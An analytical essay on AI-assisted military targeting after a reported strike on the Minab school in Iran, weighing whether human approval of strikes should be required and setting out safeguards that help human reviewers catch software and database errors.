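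A machine's good performance is a reason to use it, but not necessarily a reason to remove the human reviewer, who may still catch some of its errors. The objection that stress impairs human judgment is also weaker for strikes that a staff plans days ahead, far from any fighting.

The comparison with cars is also weak because automation increases the number of strikes, a problem Albergotti partly acknowledges. If software halves the error rate from 10 to 5 percent but lets a military strike 1,000 targets instead of 100, wrong strikes rise from 10 to 50. Researchers can also count fatal car crashes because police investigate them, while a military may never learn that it hit the wrong house.

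### Context that the data leave out

A person may know something about a target that is not in its file, but how much this helps depends on who the person is. The missiles hit the Minab school on a Saturday morning, with about 260 pupils present, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Someone familiar with Iran's school week would have expected children in any nearby school that day, but a planner with American schools in mind might have considered Saturday the safest day to attack.

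Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic made a broader version of this argument in a release carried by Common Dreams (2012). They argued that fully autonomous weapons could neither judge whether the harm to civilians outweighed the military advantage nor show the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing.

The objection is that an officer at a headquarters may have no more context than the software. In an essay summarised by Longreads (2026), Kevin T. Baker points out that the target package for the school presented it as a military facility. Baker draws on Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), a study of how formal procedures obscure the work behind them. On this account, plans look complete because they filter out whatever does not fit. The 2019 analyst's remarks about the Minab site never reached the database, so an officer who read only the package would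 have seen no sign that anything was missing.

Machines can also supply context that people lack the time to find. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose (*AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*) that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. For this reason, he favours using AI to help select targets. If the missing fact is on a school's website, software that has been told to look for it will probably find it sooner than a person would.

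People keep a clearer advantage in weighing the facts, since no database contains the number of deaths that would be excessive for a given target. Compassion is less dependable, because emotion can also make a reviewer less careful with civilian lives. In the Israeli experiments, people who felt vengeful approved more strikes. An officer who sees only coordinates and a label may feel neither compassion nor vengefulness.

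### Someone to answer for the strike

Some people would object to a machine deciding to kill even if it never made a mistake. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this argument from human dignity. The first is that a person must not become an object in a calculation. The second is that decisions about fundamental rights must come from people who deliberate and can be held accountable. Under either version, a human's approval is not enough by itself, because an officer who approves a name without considering the person behind it has not deliberated, and has arguably treated that person as an entry on a list.

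The objection is that requiring a human in the loop may provide someone to blame who is not really responsible for the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

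Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

1. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed.
2. A relief valve opened to release pressure, then jammed, and cooling water drained out.
3. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.
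4. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission criticised the management and the design of the control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators made the wrong decision, but they based it on wrong information the designers had given them.

In a similar case in 2003, a Patriot officer's order accidentally launched a missile at a Navy jet, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" also lets companies pass responsibility to their users, such as military commanders. Crootof adds that US military contractors are already protected from liability for defective products.

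Moral crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. She expects operators to take the blame mostly when an accident attracts immediate attention. The Minab strike partly fits this pattern, since officials attributed it to human error within two weeks and fuller explanations came months later. But the public still does not know who approved the target, so no individual has taken the blame.

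A strike can also leave nobody answerable, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Crootof notes that neither international nor domestic law compensates civilians for accidents. She proposes new ways to compensate them, which would also give militaries a financial reason to be careful. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute thinks war crimes law covers somewhat more cases, because a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent or recklessness. She adds that opaque software makes such cases harder to investigate. An officer who approves a strike may therefore be hard to convict, even if it is easy to blame them publicly.

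Approvers may not feel responsible either. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system blocked all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants how responsible they felt.

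Participants overseeing the drone who had only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while two options were enough to restore the feeling. But only those with a single option made better decisions, because the AI always left the right action available in the scored rounds.

An officer who can only approve or reject a target resembles a participant with one option, except that rejecting a doubtful strike usually prevents the harm, while rejecting the drone's last option could not save the drone. Officers may therefore feel more responsible than the participants did, as long as their superiors let them refuse in practice.

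Supporters of the rule can also answer Elish by making more people responsible, including the commander who set the pace and the official who bought the software without testing it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends sharing responsibility in a way that investigators can trace, for instance with logs of what the operator could see. This would make blame fairer, but it could also dilute responsibility, since Skitka found that pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone.

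### Slowness, and an enemy who does not wait

Requiring human approval limits how many targets a military can strike in a day and gives staff time to discover that they were wrong. Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy in Focus, objects to systems built to shorten deliberation and calls Minab the human cost of "treating speed as a virtue in itself". This argument holds even if the reviewer is mediocre, because a slower campaign gives everyone involved more time to raise doubts. It also supports the claim, made about Gaza, that a shortage of targets restrains an army.

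But an adversary without the rule may act first. Ross Coffman, a retired general and former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. He gave no evidence that any of the four has gained an advantage this way, and such a weapon resembles a land mine. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, warned in the same article that land mines cannot tell friend from foe and are hard to recall. Still, if two similar weapons face each other and only one needs permission to fire, that one will often lose.

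How much speed matters depends on the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide, so a one-minute check would have used all of it. If a missile launcher will drive away in half an hour, a ten-minute check takes a third of the time available. If the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, a ten-minute delay makes little difference. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy but distinguishes the constrained conditions of air defence from ground operations and cities.

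A commander might object that short delays add up over thousands of targets, but different people can review different targets at once. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. If each review took an hour, 21 reviewers on duty at all times could have kept up. For planned strikes, the main burden of the rule is therefore staffing, and much of the work can happen before the war starts.

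A military also loses some of the advantage of speed when it makes mistakes. Crootof points out that a missile fired at the wrong building can't be used on the right one, and cites evidence that US special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Both could have improved for other reasons, such as better intelligence, but there is no sign that care made the missions fail.

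Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that the United States must build autonomous weapons because others will. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she says the country is ignoring its ability to set international norms, and points to the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties are mixed evidence, since many countries joined but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the mine treaty because they felt threatened.

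### What the witnesses told Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body led by one Democrat and one Republican, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that three of them disagreed about where the problem lies.

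Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance said that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. Reviewers may lack the time, information or power to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that speeding up the kill chain makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised judgment. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, would examine how a system draws statistical inferences, how it fails and whether anyone can audit it. He thought the degree of autonomy was the wrong thing to look at.

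These diagnoses suggest different remedies: strengthening the reviewer (Mysyshyn), slowing the process or at least recording it (Klasing), and examining the software before anyone uses it (Chapa). Minab gives each some support. The reviewers apparently did not have the analyst's remarks, and Maven had cut hours of work to minutes. Testing could have revealed that Maven did not flag old records in the way some staff expected. But the record itself was wrong, so Chapa's approach would have helped only if the testers had examined the data as well as the model.

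### Keep the rule, replace it or relax it

Supporters of the rule believe that a person must control each use of force, and that militaries will gradually give up that control without a firm requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns Congress that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from killing people "without real human control". At the UN talks on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty welcomed a draft text that emphasises the role of humans (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A firm rule is attractive because people can easily tell when a military has dropped it, whereas standards for good judgment are easier to weaken quietly.

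Others would replace the rule with standards for the whole process. Kahn would rely on testing, training and doctrine, noting that militaries have not normally required human control over every tool. Crootof says that having a human in the loop "is not a solution" and wants the Pentagon to redesign how it selects targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal scholar Natali Gbele, argues that commanders' duty to verify a target requires them to assess the reliability of the AI system that shaped the decision, as well as having a person present. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) focuses less on isolated machine errors than on how AI changes the conditions in which people make judgments. This group would reject many systems that have a human approval step, and in some settings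 would accept a system without one.

Those who would relax the rule think the law of war already sets the limits and further restrictions mostly help America's enemies. Hegseth said in January that he wanted AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). President Trump called off an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger the American lead. Officials object mainly to a permanent promise to keep people in strike decisions, and few openly argue for removing them today.

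Some senior officers do not fit fully into any of these groups. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in spring 2026 that troops must be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He also said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, on the demanding condition that people have confidence it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that the public often underestimates this kind of caution. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire and civilian deaths.

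### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how many errors reviewers catch at the pace of a real war. If they catch most of them, the human-approval rule saves lives and the case for replacing it weakens. If they catch one in 20, their approval is close to a formality. Nobody has published that figure for a targeting staff.

The two sides also make different assumptions about how organisations behave. Kahn fears that requiring a human reviewer makes everyone else less careful, while supporters of the rule fear that nobody will check at all unless someone is required to. Both fears are plausible, and a military could test them by comparing units that use the same software under different approval rules.

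The objection about speed depends on how often a few minutes of review would lose a battle or let a target escape. This is unsettled, but it would probably happen often with incoming missiles, sometimes with mobile launchers and rarely with buildings. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same rule if one pictures a missile attack and the other a strike on a naval base.

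No measurement would settle the argument from dignity. If tests showed that software alone chose wrong targets half as often as software with a human reviewer, Kahn's approach would probably justify removing the human approval step for that task. Someone who believes that only a human may decide to kill another human would still want to keep it, and would have to accept the additional deaths.

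## Safeguards that make human review work

A military can do a good deal to help the people who review AI recommendations catch errors. Researchers have tested few safeguards on targeting staff, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, driving and laboratory experiments, and some safeguards are supported only by a plausible argument.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One safeguard is to make analysts write down what they see before the software shows its answer. An analyst who has recorded "water tanker, people queuing" will notice that the label "missile launcher" differs from his own description. If he had seen the label first, he might never have formed his own view. This mainly prevents errors of commission, but it can also prevent errors of omission, because an analyst searching an image that the software hasn't marked has to look at all of it.

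People may still abandon a correct answer, as the pathology experts did in 38 cases. The researchers could count those cases only because they had recorded the experts' first estimates. A targeting staff that recorded its analysts' first estimates could also find out how often each analyst abandons a correct answer.

The analyst's first judgment also depends on what he can see. If the screen shows the database label "naval facility", he will probably write the same. At Minab, it would have been more useful to hide that label too, show the analyst a recent image with the football pitch, and ask what the building was.

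The measure takes time, since the analyst repeats much of the work the software was supposed to save. A staff could limit it to a random sample of targets and every building near homes.

### Showing the age and source of the data

Software can show where the information behind each recommendation came from and when someone last confirmed it. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss such signals as "defeaters", which alert people to possible flaws in a recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by showing that nobody has confirmed a building's use since 2015. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as a recent picture of children in the yard.

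To counter automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting evidence, which suggests that a recommendation is wrong. Reports about Minab support that preference, since commanders there reportedly approved records that the databases had marked as out of date. A picture of a playground gives a commander a reason to stop, not just the uncertainty that an age warning creates.

The display also needs to show when someone last established what a building was for, not just when its record was last reviewed. Several people reviewed the Minab building after 2019 without correcting its label, so a "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuringly recent.

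Such displays probably take little work to add, but people can easily ignore them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 target buildings carry an age warning, and ten of those 500 have changed use. Then 49 of every 50 warnings are for buildings whose use hasn't changed, and staff will learn to click past them. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters can have this effect.

### Stated confidence and explanations

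A confidence figure helps a reviewer if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the targets rated 90 percent likely to be genuine really are. The reviewer can then spend more time on the doubtful targets. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review in which automation bias tended to be stronger when users had no confidence feedback for each case, or when the system recommended a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis.

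A confidence figure covers only what the software has assessed. A model may match a building to its database record with 99 percent confidence even if the record is wrong.

Explanations carry more risk. They made Israeli military personnel less likely to reject AI advice, but other experiments found that they can lead people to accept wrong advice. Both findings would make sense if explanations make people accept more advice, whether good or bad. That would help a staff that rejects too much good advice, but harm one that already approves nearly everything.

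### Deliberate friction

Epistemic friction means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its output. One way to add it is a "reflection machine", a program that questions the user about a recommendation instead of offering another answer. Researchers have developed the idea for medical decisions. For a proposed strike, it might work like this:

1. The software recommends a building as a target.
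2. Before the officer can approve it, the program asks what evidence, apart from the label, shows that the enemy's forces still use the building.
3. The officer types "satellite image".
4. The program asks when the satellite took the image and what in it looks military.
5. The officer has to open the image to answer, or else make something up.

An officer who must answer reflection questions about every target may, after a few hundred, paste in the same answer for each one. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that compulsory reflection can become routine, and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user writes. They also argue that people are less likely to defer to a program that asks questions than to one that states facts. This is only partly convincing, because an officer may take easy questions as a sign that the target is sound, and the safeguard itself would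 then lead him to make an error of omission.

Extra steps can also push reviewers toward approval if rejecting a recommendation takes more work than approving it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe this kind of pressure on doctors, who risk being flagged as "overprescribers" if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescribing system. A military should require at least as much work to approve a recommendation as to reject it.

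Evidence from driving gives little reason to rely on warnings alone. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks, and the ability to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Regulators opened an investigation into the feature and the update four months later, and the update's effect was still unclear when Kahn and colleagues wrote. Suspension at least does not depend on the driver heeding a message, and a targeting system could similarly lock out a reviewer who approves files without opening them.

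An experiment with 156 participants, part of a dissertation on military cyber-intelligence, compared three ways of making people reconsider: adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, and aids for reasoning about probability. Adversarial questioning worked best, with accuracy 13 percentage points higher than in a control group that received no help, and a larger benefit on ambiguous material. If participants were split evenly, each group had 39 people and each combination of method and type of intelligence had only 13, so the finer comparisons are weak.

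An effect that large needs confirmation by another team, and it could not carry over in full to a highly accurate system. If software is right 97 percent of the time and a reviewer approves everything, catching every error would raise accuracy by only three percentage points. The experiment also measured overall accuracy, not the share of errors caught. The result is a good reason to test such questions on targeting staff before depending on them.

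### Planted errors

Supervisors can insert recommendations they know are wrong into a reviewer's normal work and afterwards tell the reviewer which ones went unnoticed. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. This method measures the share of errors a reviewer catches, though a reliable estimate requires many planted errors. It may also keep reviewers alert, because people find rare errors harder to spot. For example, adding 30 planted errors to 1,000 recommendations that already contain 30 real ones raises the share of errors from 3 percent to nearly 6 percent.

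Planted errors have to resemble real ones, including outdated records. Supervisors also need a reliable safeguard that removes every planted target before anyone can order a strike on it. These requirements are a greater burden than the reviewer's extra work, which takes about half an hour for 30 recommendations at a minute each.

### Limits on approvals

A military could cap the number of targets each reviewer approves per shift, so that there is time to check each one properly. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the cap for an eight-hour shift would be 24, and approving 1,000 targets in a day would take 42 reviewers. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, a pace at which one person could get through 1,440 in a shift. The cap addresses errors that reviewers miss because they are rushed. Training them to be more sceptical would do little about this.

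A cap alone doesn't guarantee that officers use that time, because an officer could approve 24 targets in the first ten minutes. It works better when each file has a minimum review time and superiors don't measure success by the number of strikes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when held accountable only for a tracking task. An officer whose superiors judge him by the number of targets may likewise focus on that number instead of accuracy.

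### A second reviewer with separate data

A second reviewer is most useful if they do not see the first reviewer's decision, work from different information, and can stop the strike alone.

When the proposed target is a building, one reviewer might use the target file while a second compares old and new satellite images and searches public sources. The second reviewer could find what is missing from the file, so this separate check addresses errors of omission as well as commission. Heng recommends a broader version for decisions to use force, in which people are assigned to question groupthink and shared assumptions.

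This is one of the more expensive safeguards because it roughly doubles the number of reviewers. It may also fail unnoticed if the supposedly separate source copies the original database.

### Re-checking by software

After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg report, adds that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Centcom also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets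 before a strike.

These tools address the error of omission at Minab more directly than most of the other measures, and software can run them on thousands of files. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any discrepancy.

Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If someone drops a target after a warning but doesn't correct the record, the same building can reappear in the next plan. Nobody has published how many wrong records the tools catch or miss, or how often they raise false alarms. Palantir has a commercial interest in the subject, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington.

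The new tools could also make people check less. Before the strike, some Centcom staff wrongly expected Maven to flag old information, and now they have reason to. Suppose ten records are wrong and reviewers used to catch five. If reviewers stop looking and the software catches eight, two errors remain instead of five, but if it catches only four, six remain. Centcom therefore needs to measure what share of errors the tools catch before it lets staff depend on them.

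Experience from Somalia is another reason to measure results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US experiments with military AI there reduced civilian harm. Those experiments came years before the new tools, so they do not show that the new tools will fail.

### Training and incident reports

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that militaries train operators of decision-support systems in what the systems can and cannot do. It says operators involved in lethal operations should have to pass an examination. It also wants units to renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with the specialists who test the software.

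The most useful training material may be a short list of a system's known failures. An entry such as "Maven does not check whether this record is current" would have corrected a false belief among some of Centcom's staff before the war. A general lecture on automation bias probably would not have. The list would have to change with the software, so staff would need repeated training.

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training against automation bias could be effective, though *What is Human in Judgment?* could not establish that training was why the cadets did better than civilians. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes exercises for officers built around a fictional operation, Broken Signal, in which an adversary disrupts and distorts their information. These exercises resemble war more closely than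 a lecture does, and instructors could count how many distortions each officer catches.

Incident reports let others learn from errors already found. CSET suggests that each unit appoint a Responsible AI officer to record system flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already record other mishaps. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* also stresses getting feedback from operations to software engineers.

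An organisation that explains away reports one by one can miss a fault in the system, as a case outside the military shows. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted that hundreds of them were thieves rather than doubt the software. Any single shortfall might have been a theft, but so many shortfalls should have made people suspect the system.

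The analyst who noticed changes at Minab in 2019 in effect reported them, but in a tool with no link to the targeting database. A reporting system therefore needs someone who must respond and a way to correct the record. It also needs reports of near misses, which officers may withhold if they fear punishment. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the lack of a stronger requirement for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause could prevent more deaths from the same fault, but it would also halt valid strikes during the investigation.

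### A strike on an old barracks

In a hypothetical case, software proposes a two-storey building in a port town as a target for the first day of a campaign that starts in a week. The database lists the building as a naval barracks, and someone last confirmed that use in 2016. The navy moved out in 2019 and a clinic moved in. In 2023 an analyst checked the site for new construction but did not change the label. A recent satellite image shows an ambulance at a new gate, and a public map lists the clinic.

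| Safeguard | What happens | Does it stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known failures | The reviewer knows that the software takes the building's use from the database | No, but he has a reason to check |
| Cap on approvals | He has 20 minutes for the file | No, but he has time to check |
| Judging first, label visible | He writes "barracks" | No |
| Judging first, label hidden | He sees the ambulance and writes "possibly medical" | Probably |
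| Date of last review | The screen shows 2023 | No |
| Date of last confirmed use | The screen shows 2016 | Only if old records require a new check |
| Confidence and explanation | The software gives a 96 percent match and explains the navy's importance | No, and they make approval more likely |
| Reflection machine | It asks for evidence of current military use, and he finds none | Possibly, if he takes the question seriously |
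| Second reviewer, separate data | She finds the clinic on the map | Yes, if either reviewer can stop it |
| Automated re-checking | The software flags the conflict between the map and the database | Yes, if someone has to resolve the flag |
| Planted errors | An earlier test showed that he often misses old records | No, unless his supervisor acted on the result |
| Incident report | Staff correct the database after someone finds the error | No, but it protects the clinic next time |

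Several measures could save the clinic, but most of them depend on the same visible or public traces. Suppose judging first with the label hidden catches 50 percent of such errors, the reflection machine 20 percent, the second reviewer 70 percent and the software 60 percent. If the measures work independently, about 5 percent of errors get past all four (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4). But if one in five changed buildings has left no trace on maps or in images, all four measures will miss those buildings, and the share rises to about 24 percent.

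A firm rule against striking any fixed site until someone has recently confirmed its use would stop a strike even when no one suspects that the building is a clinic. Analysts would then have to watch the building or find another source of information. Senior officers might still need to override the rule in an emergency, but they should have to name each building and give a written reason.

If the building is still a barracks, the delay will usually do little harm, because the building will still be there next week. The larger burden is checking thousands of old files, which took more than a year for the North Korean targets. A military that starts checking after the order to attack will have to leave many targets off its list or break its own rule.

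### When there are only seconds

Most of these measures take too long for a crew facing a missile, which has no time to write down a first judgment, answer a series of questions or wait for a second reviewer to search other sources. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions people must make within seconds, but point out that a military can do some of the reflection earlier in the operation.

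CSET's recommendation to set criteria in advance fits this situation best. Commanders would decide when, where and under what conditions a unit may use a system, and prepare to change its settings as the risks change. They might allow a Patriot battery to use automatic mode only during an expected missile attack and while friendly aircraft stay out of the area. Officers could debate that rule for hours before the crew has to apply it.

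Training, incident reports and exercises with planted errors also still work when time is short, because they happen before or after the engagement. Automated checks can run during it if they are fast enough. A display can also help if it shows one important fact, such as the failed identification system that the sailors on the Gettysburg did not know about, but an explanation several sentences long would be useless.

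The designers must also decide what the system does if time runs out before anyone responds. Holding fire may be fatal when a missile is approaching a ship, but it is nearly always the better default for a planned strike on a building. An officer with 20 seconds to review a name on a list is usually rushed because the list is long, and his superiors can give him more time.
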